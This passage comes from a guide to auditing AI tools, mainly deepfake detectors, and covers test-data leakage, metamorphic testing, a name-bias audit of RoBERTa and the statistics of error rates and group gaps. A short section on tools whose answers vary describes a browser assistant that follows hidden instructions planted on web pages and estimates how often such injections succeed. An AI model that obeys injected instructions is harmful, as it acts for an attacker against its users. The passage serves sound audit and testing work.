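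Auditors can ask the developer for digital fingerprints of the training files and compare them with fingerprints of their own test inputs. This won't catch a clip that someone has cropped or re-uploaded, so it is safer to use material recorded after training ended. Auditors should also check that no one appears in both the training and test sets.

Test data from the same source as the training data can make a model look better than it is, even when the two sets don't overlap. In the competition behind FakeFinder, for example, half of the final test set was new videos of paid actors and the other half came from the Internet. Dolhansky and colleagues scored entries by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. Lower is better, and answering "50% likely to be fake" every time gives 0.69. The top five entries scored between 0.17 and 0.22 on the actor videos but between 0.66 and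 0.70 on the Internet videos. NTech scored 0.704 on those, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

Dolhansky and colleagues were more positive, because the best models still had an AUROC of 0.734 on the Internet videos. This means that a randomly chosen fake got a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine video about 73% of the time. However, the detectors' confidence scores were a poor guide to whether a particular video was fake.

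The third problem is tuning. A developer who tries 200 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score has partly fitted the model to the test, even if no test video entered the training data. To limit this, the organisers of the contest described in *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* gave participants 24 hours to run their detectors on unlabelled test data, and scored the top entries again on a private set. In Facebook's competition, the organisers put the logos of YouTube channels known for deepfakes on genuine videos, to expose any model that had learned to recognise the channel.

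A high score may not mean that a detector has learned much about forgery. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) added the simplest kind of classifier to a general-purpose video model that had not been trained to spot fakes. On a benchmark with videos from 31 generators, it reached an AUROC of 0.885, against 0.898 for the best specialised detector. They conclude that such benchmarks largely reward a general understanding of video. That may overstate the result, since a general model could also pick up real traces of forgery. But the result is a good reason to ask what, besides forgery, separates the fakes from the genuine videos in a developer's test set.

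### FakeFinder and the face swaps

Brennen and Ashley discovered FakeFinder's undisclosed reliance on face swaps by asking what "fake" had meant during training. The detectors trained on the competition's videos could learn only what distinguished those labelled "fake" from the others. If all those fakes were face swaps, the detectors might miss a video in which someone had altered the lips or invented the whole scene. A user who didn't know this could take a low score as evidence that a video was genuine in every respect.

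The auditors couldn't say which other fakes the tool would catch. Brennen and Ashley understood that the competition's test videos included "cheapfakes", which people make without machine learning, for example by changing the frame rate. They suspected that the organisers wanted to see whether detectors would generalise beyond face swaps. But they didn't know how the organisers had decided what counted as fake in the test set, so they could infer little about any particular kind of fake from good results on it.

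The organisers' own paper, published the year before the audit, answers part of the question. Dolhansky and colleagues define a deepfake as a video with a swapped face produced by a deep neural network, and all four methods they list for making the training fakes swap faces. The paper also suggests that the auditors had misunderstood the frame-rate changes. These were one of many disturbances that the organisers added to about 79% of the test videos, including genuine ones, to make the task harder. They didn't turn a genuine video into a fake. The paper doesn't say exactly what kinds of fake the Internet videos contained.

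Two IQT Labs data scientists, Hampel-Arias and Lomnitz, also describe the fakes as face swaps in an undated post, *DeepFake Detection Challenge*, and say that the organisers hid the details until the competition had closed. So the information existed, some of it within the organisation that built FakeFinder, but not where a user would look for it.

The finding has two weak points. The sixth detector, Boken, came from a different competition, so what the auditors learned about Facebook's data doesn't apply to it. And the auditors inferred the limitation from the training data without reporting a test on other kinds of fake. IQT Labs later wrote that FakeFinder could reliably identify only face swaps, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Testing the detectors on a hundred clips with altered lips and a hundred fully generated ones would have helped to check that claim. Reading about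 the training data took far less work, though, and showed the auditors which clips to collect.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024 and newer fakes

Several groups have since tested other detectors on fakes unlike those in their training data. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. The material came from social media and TrueMedia.org, a free detection service popular with journalists. Analysts labelled the items by tracing their sources and looking for signs of manipulation, and left out any they couldn't decide on.

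On this collection, the AUROC of open-source detectors was on average 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the academic datasets their developers had used. These percentages are relative, so the drop for image detectors took their average from 0.97 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The video figure looks too high, because the scores listed for the three video detectors fall from an average of 0.93 to 0.55, which is about 41%.

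Auditors learn more from a detector's accuracy on each slice of the test data than from its average accuracy. Two of the video detectors were about 21% less accurate on clips that appeared to come from a diffusion model, the technology behind generators such as OpenAI's Sora. Accuracy was 31% lower on videos that mixed real and fake faces. When Chandra and colleagues trained the detectors further on part of the collection, the gap for diffusion videos shrank to about 5%, but the gap for changes outside the face, such as an altered object, doubled to 35%.

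Commercial detectors did better, but none of the 22 reached 90% accuracy. The best one for video was right 78% of the time. People had often flagged these items because they couldn't tell whether the items were real, so the collection is harder than a random sample of online media. That makes it more relevant to a newsroom that uses a detector mainly on doubtful clips.

Later tests had similar results. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes and of genuine media that people had called fake. The best detector from academia or government had an AUROC of about 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos, and paid tools generally did better than free ones. The genuine images differed from those in laboratory datasets, partly because social media platforms had compressed and shrunk them. Auditors who update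 only the fakes in their test sets could therefore still underestimate false alarms.

The most direct evidence on the face-swap problem is from *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, September 2026). *DF26* started with 271 genuine clips of a single person speaking. An AI model described each clip, and seven video generators created new clips from the descriptions or, in some cases, from the first frame. Every clip lasted five seconds and had the same resolution, so the detectors couldn't use length or resolution to tell genuine clips from generated ones.

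Nine detectors trained on an older set of manipulated faces had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.94 on a newer set of manipulated faces, but 0.44 to 0.70 on fully generated clips. One detector fell from 0.94 to 0.50. On clips from commercial generators, that detector scored 0.35, so it usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real clips. People recognised only 52.6% of the fakes.

These results don't show that generated video is undetectable, because none of the nine detectors had trained on it. Miyachi and Uys, who work for the detection company BitMind, report an AUROC of 0.82 on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos for a detector that the company keeps retraining on new fakes. They also report that the detector catches only 24% of the fakes when its threshold is set to flag 1% of genuine videos. The second figure would matter more to a newsroom that can tolerate few false alarms.

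### Tests that need no correct answer

Auditors can use a clip even when nobody can say whether it is genuine. In a metamorphic test, they compare the tool's outputs for two related inputs, so they only need to know how the outputs should relate. For example, mirroring a clip from left to right should barely change the detector's score. If 15 of 100 clips get a different verdict when mirrored, at least 15 of the 200 verdicts must be wrong, whichever clips are fake.

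A detector that gives every clip a score of 0.1 would pass every test of this kind and still be useless. The expected relation can also be wrong. Heavy compression removes some of the traces a detector looks for, so a lower score for a compressed fake may be reasonable. Miyachi and Uys report that the AUROC of their image detector fell from 0.94 to 0.86 under JPEG compression and to 0.80 when they shrank the images. Auditors should decide before testing which changes ought to be harmless, and use those that happen in practice.

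It is hard to guess which changes will matter. In Facebook's competition, a filter that put a crown of flowers on the speaker's forehead caused larger errors than one that put a dog's nose and mouth over the speaker's own. This surprised Dolhansky and colleagues. But they compared averages over different videos, and applying both filters to the same videos would give a more reliable comparison.

In 2020, Ribeiro and co-authors proposed CheckList, a behavioural checklist that organises tests of language models in a table. The rows are abilities the model needs, such as understanding negation or recognising names. The columns are three kinds of test: simple cases with a known answer, changes that should make no difference, and changes that should move the output in a known direction. Testers write templates, and software fills them in to produce many examples. In the paper's user study, people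 who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

The idea works for other tools too. Part of a checklist for the newsroom's detector might look like this:

| Ability | Simple case | Should make no difference | Should change the score one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot altered lips | Flag a clear close-up with crudely altered lips | Mirror the clip | Alter the lips in a genuine clip, and the score should rise |
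| Cope with several faces | Pass a genuine clip of four people | Crop out an empty chair | Swap one of the four faces, and the score should rise |
| Cope with messaging apps | Pass a genuine clip after one upload | Rename the file | Send a fake through the app five times, and the score should not rise |

A checklist tests only the cases its writers thought of. It is also a poor guide to how often a failure will happen in use, because nobody knows how closely the invented cases resemble real ones. But it is easy to repeat whenever the developer releases a new version.

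### Thirteen novels with new names

IQT Labs' test of how well RoBERTa finds names from different languages used altered copies on a large scale. Calix and Ben-Joseph, in *Saisiyat is where it is at! Auditing multi-lingual AI models*, describe the method:

1. Take 13 classic novels in English, such as *The Great Gatsby*, in which people have already marked every mention of a character.
2. Replace those mentions with names from one language, chosen at random. In the Russian version of *Anne of Green Gables*, Anne could become Ольга.
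3. Run the model and calculate its recall, the share of the names that it finds.
4. Do the same with English names, as a control.
5. Divide the recall for each language by the recall for English. A difference of less than 20% doesn't count as bias.

Only the names change, so the surrounding text can't explain a difference. The control also uses new names, so English gets no advantage from characters as famous as Gatsby. The test only measures how well the model finds Russian names in English prose, not in Russian documents.

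The auditors expected to find bias and at first found none. Recall varied slightly between languages, but no language crossed the 20% threshold until the auditors tested Saisiyat, a language spoken by a small community in Taiwan.

The auditors then investigated why recall was lower for the Saisiyat names. RoBERTa splits words into fragments, and these names contained unusual ones, including a colon, a vertical bar and an apostrophe in a row. The auditors suspected that this combination appeared rarely or never in the training data. To check, they added the combination to the end of names from other languages, and recall fell for all of them. When they added "son" instead, as in Robertson or Anderson, recall rose. For example, the model found the Spanish name Sofía more easily as "Sofíason". According to IQT Labs, RoBERTa seemed to rely more on fragments that are common in names than on grammar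 and context.

The auditors also tried the fragment on a related model that fills in blanks. They gave it sentences such as "Nina is carefully holding a ___" and used another model to score how positive the completed sentence sounded. The average score was negative for only a few languages, including Korean and Arabic, when the sentences used ordinary names, but it was negative for almost all of them when the sentences used the Saisiyat fragment. An attacker could exploit such a weakness, but it could also harm someone with a rare name, for instance if a company used the model to rank job applicants.

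These experiments are more convincing than the first result because they changed only the fragment. They also make it less clear that the problem is bias against a language, since three punctuation marks in the middle of a name might confuse the model whatever the language. Testing Saisiyat names without those marks would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. The reported scores are for recall, so they don't show whether the "son" trick also makes the model mistake words such as "season" for names.

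### Where to stop

Trying one language after another until something fails is a poor way to search, because it depends on luck and a single failure among many attempts may be due to chance. Auditors who search this way should report every language they tried.

A better plan starts from a guess about the cause. The model behind the RoBERTa test was trained on a great deal of English and Russian, much less Korean and no Saisiyat. The auditors could have tested three languages from each of these levels, nine in all. Even this might have missed the problem, since they had already tried Amis, another language of Taiwan, without finding a marked gap. Once they understood the role of fragments, they could test rare combinations of characters directly instead of searching by language.

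For the newsroom, a sensible rule would be to test every slice in the scope, then spend two days on unplanned cases and follow up any failure. The report can then list the slices and the time spent.

Some researchers have proposed a more mechanical rule based on neuron coverage. Software testers often measure which lines of a program their tests have run. A neural network doesn't have separate lines of code for each case, so neuron coverage is instead the share of its neurons (small calculating units) whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Auditors may be tempted to keep adding inputs until this share approaches 100%.

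The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak. A test can't reveal a bug in a line of code it never runs, but every input to a typical network passes through the same calculations, and the result depends on how thousands of neurons act together. Ordinary X-rays could activate nearly every neuron in the hip-fracture model without including a single patient with Paget's disease. The threshold for "activated" is also arbitrary. When Harel-Canada and co-authors tested the measure in 2020, they found that raising coverage produced test sets whose inputs were less natural and revealed fewer defects. It makes more sense to count the inputs that cover each real-world condition, such as clips that show several faces in poor light.

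### Keeping test data secret and using it again

A good test set takes months to build, so it is wasteful to use it for a single audit. Chadda and colleagues, from IQT Labs and UL's digital safety institute, propose keeping it in what they call an evaluation authority, a trusted organisation that runs the same tests on many products. They turned the RoBERTa name test into a working example:

1. A developer submits a model, or someone selects a public one.
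2. The authority runs it on the protected data inside its own computer system, where the developer can't see the inputs.
3. The system combines the results into a dated report that contains only overall findings.
4. When the model changes, the authority runs the test again, and readers can compare the two reports.

Chadda and colleagues compared three public models on the name test. They reported results by language but didn't recommend a model, because the right choice depends on which languages the user needs. To show that the system isn't limited to language, they also used it to measure how blurring affects six image classifiers.

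When auditors keep the test inputs secret, a developer who learns that a model does badly on Somali names may find the model hard to repair without knowing which names failed. Chadda and colleagues accept this because they want developers to fix the cause instead of training on the test examples. A compromise is to release a few failed examples and then replace them in the test set.

A secret test set also becomes less secret with use. A developer who submits 50 versions can learn a lot from 50 overall scores, so the authority should limit the number of attempts. If a tool runs only on the vendor's machines, the vendor receives every test input and can keep it. Published inputs offer no protection, so a secret set should contain names that aren't in Daisy Bell, a name-testing program that IQT Labs had released.

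Because outsiders can't check secret test data, the authority should at least publish where the inputs came from, how many there are in each slice and who labelled them, and let an independent reviewer inspect the rest. It also has to add new material. Even if a set of face swaps from 2019 had stayed secret, testing on it would show very little about how well a tool detects the fakes that readers send the newsroom now.

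## Measuring error rates and gaps between groups

Auditors count the tool's right and wrong answers on the test inputs. These inputs are only a sample, so the tool's true error rate could be higher or lower than the measured one. Estimating how much higher or lower takes little arithmetic, and auditors should do most of it before testing, while they can still collect more clips.

They also have to settle in advance what counts as an error. Some detectors give a third verdict, such as "Suspicious". In *Benchmarking and Cross-Platform Evaluation of Public Deepfake Detection Models*, a test on viral videos, the measured share of fakes caught varied widely depending on how the testers counted that verdict. If a detector calls 50 of 100 fakes "Fake", 30 "Suspicious" and 20 "Real", it has caught 80% of them if "Suspicious" counts as a flag and 50% if it doesn't. The newsroom can count it as a flag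 if its editors send suspicious clips to a second editor.

### How far off a measured rate can be

The newsroom's detector flagged 31 of 400 genuine clips, or 7.75%, and the newsroom can tolerate 5%. For a rate p measured on n cases, a rough 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The method used to calculate a 95% confidence interval gives a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of samples. Here the range is 5.1% to 10.4%, so the detector very probably exceeds the 5% limit. If it had flagged 25 clips, the measured rate of 6.25% would still have been above the limit, but the interval would have run from 3.9% to 8.6%. The auditors couldn't have said whether the detector met the limit.

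The normal-approximation formula for a confidence interval is unreliable when errors are very rare. If there are no errors, it gives a range from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the tool never fails. Auditors can instead calculate the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The failure rate could still be as high as about 5% after 60 trials without a failure, or about 1% after 300.

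*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence of harm in medicine, recommends the rule of three for samples of more than 30. For smaller samples, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With no failures in ten trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, so a subset of ten clips is too small to confirm that a detector is good, though it can reveal a terrible one.

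Both calculations assume independent trials. If all 300 clips show one speaker in one room, they are weak evidence about other speakers.

### How often an alarm is right

An editor who sees a flag wants to know how likely the clip is to be fake. That depends on the error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of incoming clips that are fake.

Take a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips, and suppose that 1% of incoming clips are fake. Of 10,000 clips, 100 are fake, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine clips. Only 90 of its 585 alarms are right, or about 15%. The same detector looks very different elsewhere:

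| Share of clips that are fake | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Test sets often contain as many fakes as genuine clips, so a vendor can truthfully advertise the figure in the top row even when the customer will get the one in the third. For the newsroom, an alarm that is right 15% of the time is reason enough to check a clip again, but too weak a reason to reject it. A pass is also less informative than it looks. Only about 0.1% of the clips that pass are fake, but only 1% of all the clips were fake to begin with.

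Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues (2019), in *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset*, offer a correction for test sets with too many fakes. They estimate the share of correct alarms in real use as

TP / (TP + α × FP),

where α is the number of genuine videos per fake in real use, divided by the number per fake in the test set. In a test with 400 fakes and 400 genuine clips, the detector above would have 360 true positives and 20 false positives. With 99 genuine clips per fake in real use, α is 99, and the formula again gives 15%.

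The correction also magnifies chance variation in the number of false positives. Dolhansky and colleagues thought social media might realistically have ten million genuine videos per fake, but they reported results with α set to only 100. Their data contained so few genuine videos that, with a larger α, any false positive would have swung the result. Auditors who expect fakes to be rare therefore need many more genuine clips than fakes.

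### How many cases a comparison needs

The newsroom's threat model includes the possibility that the detector flags genuine clips of dark-skinned people more often. To test this, the auditors choose the smallest gap that would matter, then calculate how many genuine clips they need from each group. For true rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number per group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

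The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent gap to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it detects a real gap of the chosen size four times out of five.

Distinguishing a false positive rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 435 genuine clips per group. Bhandari, Petrisor and Schemitsch (2007), in *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, work through the same percentages for two treatments of ankle fractures and get 433, because they round the multipliers. Smaller gaps require far more clips. Distinguishing 5% from 7.5% takes about 1,470 per group.

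The newsroom's 400 genuine clips are too few for either comparison. If they were split evenly between the groups, the auditors would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between error rates of 5% and 13%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller gap. A finding of "no significant difference" on those clips would therefore be weak evidence of equal treatment. Medicine has the same problem. According to a review cited by Bhandari and colleagues, more than 90% of 117 orthopaedic trials that found no significant difference were too small to settle the question.

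Auditors can learn more from a small sample by comparing average scores instead of error rates, since a score carries more information than a yes or no. In another review that Bhandari and colleagues cite, 37% of small trials that measured a quantity had adequate power, against 18.6% of those that counted outcomes. However, people act on a detector's yes-or-no results, and two groups with similar average scores can have quite different shares of clips on the wrong side of the threshold.

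### Testing many gaps at once

An auditor who checks enough groups will find a gap by chance. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Jafari and Ansari-Pour (2018), in *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?*, explain two common ways to limit false alarms when running many tests. Both use the p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups don't really differ. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, so with 20 tests a result needs a p-value below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses more real gaps. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps the auditors report. In an example with ten tests, four results were significant before correction,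 three after Benjamini-Hochberg and two after Bonferroni.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure suits a first search for gaps, where a false positive leads only to some extra testing. Auditors should apply a stricter standard before accusing a vendor of bias, and retesting the suspected gap on new clips is the most convincing step. In both cases, the report has to list every comparison, as with the languages in the RoBERTa test.

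### FakeFinder's bias test

BNH.AI tested Selimsef and NTech on the hand-labelled videos. Brennen and Ashley, in *Do deepfakes discriminate?*, describe three measures, with White people and men as the comparison groups:

- The adverse impact ratio is one group's rate of a given outcome divided by the comparison group's rate. The outcome here was a "fake" verdict, and a ratio below 0.8 failed.
- Differential validity compares accuracy and error rates between groups.
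- T-tests, which check whether chance could explain a difference between two averages, compared the scores that the detectors gave to correctly flagged fakes.

The lawyers ran these measures four times on Selimsef and twice on NTech, using both training and test videos. They didn't look at combined groups such as Black women. A set of slides by Hall and Burt, also titled *Do Deepfakes Discriminate?*, gives example results. The error ratios match those reported for NTech, and the small score differences suggest that the figures come from the training videos.

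| Groups compared | Adverse impact ratio | Ratio of false positive rates | Ratio of false negative rates | Average score on caught fakes | p-value for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian to White | 1.004 | 6.438 | 0.394 | 1.7% higher | 0.0003 |
| Black to White | 0.821 | 0 | 3.488 | 2.3% lower | 0.07 |
| South Asian to White | 0.694 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% higher | 0.0004 |
| Female to male | 1.035 | Undefined, as men had no false positives | 2.276 | 0.7% lower | 0.16 |

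Only the South Asian ratio failed the 0.8 threshold, and it failed for both detectors. The auditors attributed this to the shortage of South Asian examples. On the test videos, NTech's average scores for caught fakes differed by about 11% between White and Black faces and between men and women, which the auditors considered a problem.

The most quoted result is that East Asian faces had 644% of the false positive rate of White faces, or 6.44 times the rate. In their overview, *What happened when we audited a deepfake detection tool called FakeFinder*, Brennen and Ashley report little sign of bias when the models were right, but uneven failures when they were wrong. One would also expect this pattern from ratios of very small numbers.

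### What the 644% rests on

Hall and Burt's tables give ratios without the counts behind them, but some arithmetic narrows the counts down. If the White false positive rate is f, the East Asian rate is 6.438f. The slides also give the ratio of the shares of genuine clips that the detector correctly passed:

(1 − 6.438f) / (1 − f) = 0.973.

Solving this gives false alarm rates of about 0.5% for White faces and 3% for East Asian ones. One false alarm among 206 genuine White clips and one among 32 genuine East Asian clips would reproduce the published figures. Larger counts, such as two among 412 and two among 64, would also fit, but the audit used only a small subset of the data, so the actual counts were probably low.

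With counts that small, chance is a good explanation. If the detector treated both groups alike and made two false alarms among these 238 clips, at least one would fall in the East Asian group about 25% of the time. One error in 32 is also compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 16%.

The clips weren't independent either. Of the 66 people in the preview data, Dolhansky and colleagues estimate that 9% were East Asian and 3% South Asian, which makes about six people and two people. The organisers cut most of the longer videos into three clips, and one person could appear in several videos. When each person supplies k clips, the sample is worth only about

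n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent clips, where ρ runs from 0 (one person's clips are no more alike than anyone else's) to 1 (they all give the same result). With 32 clips from six people and ρ at 0.5, the sample is worth about ten.

This also weakens the t-tests. Six runs with four comparisons each give 24 tests, so the chance of at least one false alarm would be 71% if the tests were independent. The two smallest p-values would survive a Bonferroni correction, but they are valid only if each clip is independent evidence. The p-value for South Asian faces may reflect little more than two individuals.

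The detector flagged no genuine clips of Black people, but the resulting ratio of zero is no more reassuring. If there were 60 such clips, then by the rule of three, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 5%, ten times the White rate.

The missed fakes deserved more attention than they got. A similar calculation gives false negative rates of about 2% for White faces and 7% for Black faces. Because most of the clips were fakes, these rates are based on more clips than the false positive rates, although only about 13 of the 66 people were Black. They are also more relevant to the concern about Biden and Obama that prompted the test.

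Hall and Burt say that 28% of the preview videos were fakes, but Dolhansky and colleagues report 0.28 genuine videos for each fake. That makes about 78% of the videos fakes and leaves few genuine clips on which a false positive could occur. The dataset's description also casts doubt on the auditors' suspicion that Selimsef was overfitted. The organisers had reduced the frame rate, resolution or encoding quality of two-thirds of the test clips, which could have caused some or all of the drop in accuracy.

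### Does the four-fifths rule suit a detector?

The 0.8 threshold comes from US employment law. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If a company hires 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the threshold. Brennen and Ashley write that they borrowed thresholds from established areas because none existed for tools like FakeFinder. A fixed threshold stops auditors from choosing one after they have seen the results, and a client's lawyers will recognise the 0.8 figure.

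Under the regulation, a difference smaller than the threshold can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. The rule may also lose its official standing. According to the National Law Review, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind interpretive parts of the guidelines that contain it, with final action projected for November 2026.

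Being hired benefits every applicant, but a detector's "fake" verdict can help or harm. It protects someone whose face a forger has stolen, but someone whose genuine video the detector flags may have the video removed or be unjustly accused. TranSpread's *Fairness or folly?* (2026) mentions both of these harms, along with increased surveillance. The adverse impact ratio adds helpful and harmful "fake" verdicts together, so nobody can tell from a low ratio whether a group is better or worse off.

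The ratio also depends on what share of each group's clips are fakes. NTech made no mistakes on South Asian faces in Hall and Burt's table, yet the South Asian ratio failed. If the tables describe the same run, roughly 80% of the White clips were fakes, compared with about 55% of the South Asian clips, so even a perfect detector would have scored about 0.7 and failed. The auditors were right to blame the data, but adding South Asian clips would have helped only if the share of fakes had become similar to that of the White clips.

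Auditors can avoid both problems by separately comparing false positive rates on genuine clips and false negative rates on fakes. The four-fifths threshold still works badly on these rates. A detector that catches 98% of fakes of one group and 79% of fakes of another has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, even though it misses fakes of the second group about ten times as often. False positive rates of 0.5% and 0.7% give a ratio of 1.4, which is outside the 0.8 to 1.25 range that Hall and Burt accept, yet the difference is two genuine clips in a thousand.

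A better limit is based on the harm a gap would cause. The newsroom might decide that false positive rates can differ by at most three percentage points, because a wider gap would noticeably delay stories about one group. Whatever limit the auditors use, they should print the counts, both rates and the difference beside any ratio. FakeFinder's readers would have learned much more from "one of 32 genuine clips against one of 206" than from "644%".

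### A larger test, and whose labels to use

*Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) tested the competition's five winners, including Selimsef and NTech, on 4,945 of its test videos. The people in the videos had stated their own age and gender. Eight raters judged each person's skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very pale) to type VI (very dark). Each person was assigned the type with the most votes, with uncertain votes counting half.

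Selimsef's log loss (lower is better) was 0.147 on skin type I and 0.265 on type VI, while NTech's was 0.142 and 0.209. Hazirbas and colleagues treat "real" as the positive class, so the "false negatives" in their tables are genuine videos labeled fake. Selimsef made 246 of these errors, and about 48% involved people with the two darkest skin types, who make up roughly a third of the wider dataset. If their share of the genuine test videos was similar, Selimsef wrongly flagged their videos at about 1.8 times the rate for everyone else. The same calculation for NTech, which made 142 errors, gives 1.6 times.

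The researchers worked for Facebook, which ran the competition, but their result is still better evidence of a gap than the 644% figure because it is based on hundreds of errors and many more people. It is also in the opposite direction from the zero false positives for Black faces in BNH.AI's sample, which is another sign that the sample was too small.

Whether self-reported labels are the right ones depends on the audit's question. A detector responds to pixels, so if poor contrast on dark skin causes the errors, raters' judgments of appearance are relevant. If the question is whether a tool disadvantages people of a particular ethnic group, strangers' guesses from a video are a weak substitute for asking them. The Fitzpatrick scale is also flawed because it describes how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and three of its six types cover white skin while only one covers black skin.

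Random mistakes in group labels usually make a gap between groups look smaller. If two equally large groups have false positive rates of 5% and 10%, mislabelling a tenth of each group as the other would produce measured rates of 5.5% and 9.5%. Detecting this narrower gap would take about 680 clips per group instead of 435. Mistakes that depend on the clip are more dangerous because they can create a false gap. If labellers tend to call a face darker when the lighting is poor, and poor lighting also confuses the detector, the auditors will find a gap between skin tones that is really caused by lighting. Labellers should therefore work without seeing the detector's scores, and two of them should label each clip so that the report can state how often they agreed.

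### Failures found by searching

The calculations so far are valid only if auditors chose the inputs without regard to whether the tool would fail on them. In a search, testers deliberately look for inputs that make it fail. Suppose a tester spends two days cropping and blurring fakes, tries 200 versions, keeps refining the promising ones and gets 30 past the detector. That 15% success rate reflects the tester's skill and persistence. A better tester might reach 60% with the same detector, and neither figure estimates the share of fakes the newsroom will miss.

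Drug regulators face a similar problem with side effects that doctors and patients choose to report. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against turning such reports into frequencies, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

A failed search for attacks that work doesn't show how often attacks would succeed. If 300 attacks fail, auditors can't use the rule of three to conclude that the risk is below 1%, because the attacks aren't a random sample of what the next attacker will try. The report can describe the methods, the hours spent and the testers' skills so readers can judge how thorough the search was.

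Once a tester finds a crop and blur that works, auditors can run a second test to measure how often it works. They apply exactly that change to 100 fakes drawn at random and count how many pass. If 62 do, the attack's estimated success rate on such fakes is 62%, with an interval of about 52% to 72%.

### Tools whose answers vary

Language models and the assistants built on them often respond differently to the same input, whereas many detectors return the same score for the same file every time. A browser assistant like Comet's might ignore a hidden instruction on one run and follow it on the next, so running each test once can easily miss the fault. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 90% chance of failing on a single run, a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row and a 5% chance of failing 29 times in a row.

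Repeating the same tasks doesn't replace testing more of them. Suppose auditors give an assistant 100 tasks and run each ten times. If the runs of one task are fairly alike, with ρ at 0.5, the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 180 independent ones, by the formula for clips from the same person. If auditors run 30 tasks ten times each and none of the 300 runs fails, the rule of three supports an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, but only for those 30 tasks. For new tasks of the same kind, the bound on the share that would fail at least once in ten runs is closer to 10%.

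An average failure rate can also hide whether failures are concentrated in a few tasks or spread across all of them. With a 5% failure rate over 100 tasks, five tasks may fail every time, and users can learn to avoid them. Or every task may fail one time in twenty, so none is safe to leave unattended. Auditors should therefore report how many tasks failed at least once and how many failed every time, along with the average.

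The most relevant of these figures depends on the threat. For accidents, the average over ordinary tasks comes closest to what users will experience. For an attacker who can try repeatedly, the chance of at least one success matters more, because one is enough. If an injected instruction works 5% of the time and the attacker can place it on 50 pages that the assistant will read, that chance is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, provided the attempts are independent.

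## Probing the code and the model for weaknesses

An error rate measures how a tool performs on inputs like those in the test, but not what a hostile file could do to the computer that opens it or how hard it would be to fool the model. To find out, auditors have to examine the software and attack the tool themselves. They usually start with automated checks that can run in minutes, and save the slow, skilled work for the parts ranked highest in the threat model.

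### Matching dependencies to known vulnerabilities

A tool's dependencies are the outside software packages it relies on, and public databases such as CVE list their known vulnerabilities by package and version. Brennen and Ashley listed FakeFinder's dependencies and their versions in a table and searched for matches in CVE and in exploit-db, a collection of published attacks. They then checked each match against FakeFinder's code, because a flaw in a package matters only if the tool uses the faulty part in a way an attacker can reach.

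A companion review, IQT Labs' *Open Source Software Nutrition Labels*, examined how well outside developers maintain the packages FakeFinder uses. It sorted the packages by a score from 0 to 100 that the security firm Snyk calculates from community and security data. FakeFinder's six detectors relied directly on 93 packages, and one detector, WM, accounted for 71 of them. The reviewers found no serious concerns and picked out a handful of packages for follow-up. They also questioned whether WM was worth the additional exposure created by its dependencies, a useful recommendation that didn't depend on finding a flaw.

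The review covered only direct dependencies, although each package may rely on many others. It also took its list of packages from the six detectors' files, but FakeFinder's worst flaw was in the API. A longer list wouldn't have revealed that flaw, because FakeFinder's own developers wrote the code that contained it. Databases also can't list flaws that nobody has reported or malicious packages that someone has only just uploaded.

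One of the YOLOv7 audit's eight questions was whether the outside packages were up to date, but none of the 12 findings answers it. Crighton and colleagues recommend that the maintainers use pip-audit, a program that automatically checks packages for known vulnerabilities. Auditors can easily run such a program themselves, and should date the result because new vulnerabilities keep appearing.

Auditors need to check cloud services separately, because a package scan can't detect problems introduced when someone installs the tool. FakeFinder's documentation tells users to give the detectors' machines read-only access to storage. Brennen and Ashley point out that a user who lacks permission to set this up might use their own credentials on the machines instead. An attacker could then alter the stored weights.

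### Scanning the code automatically

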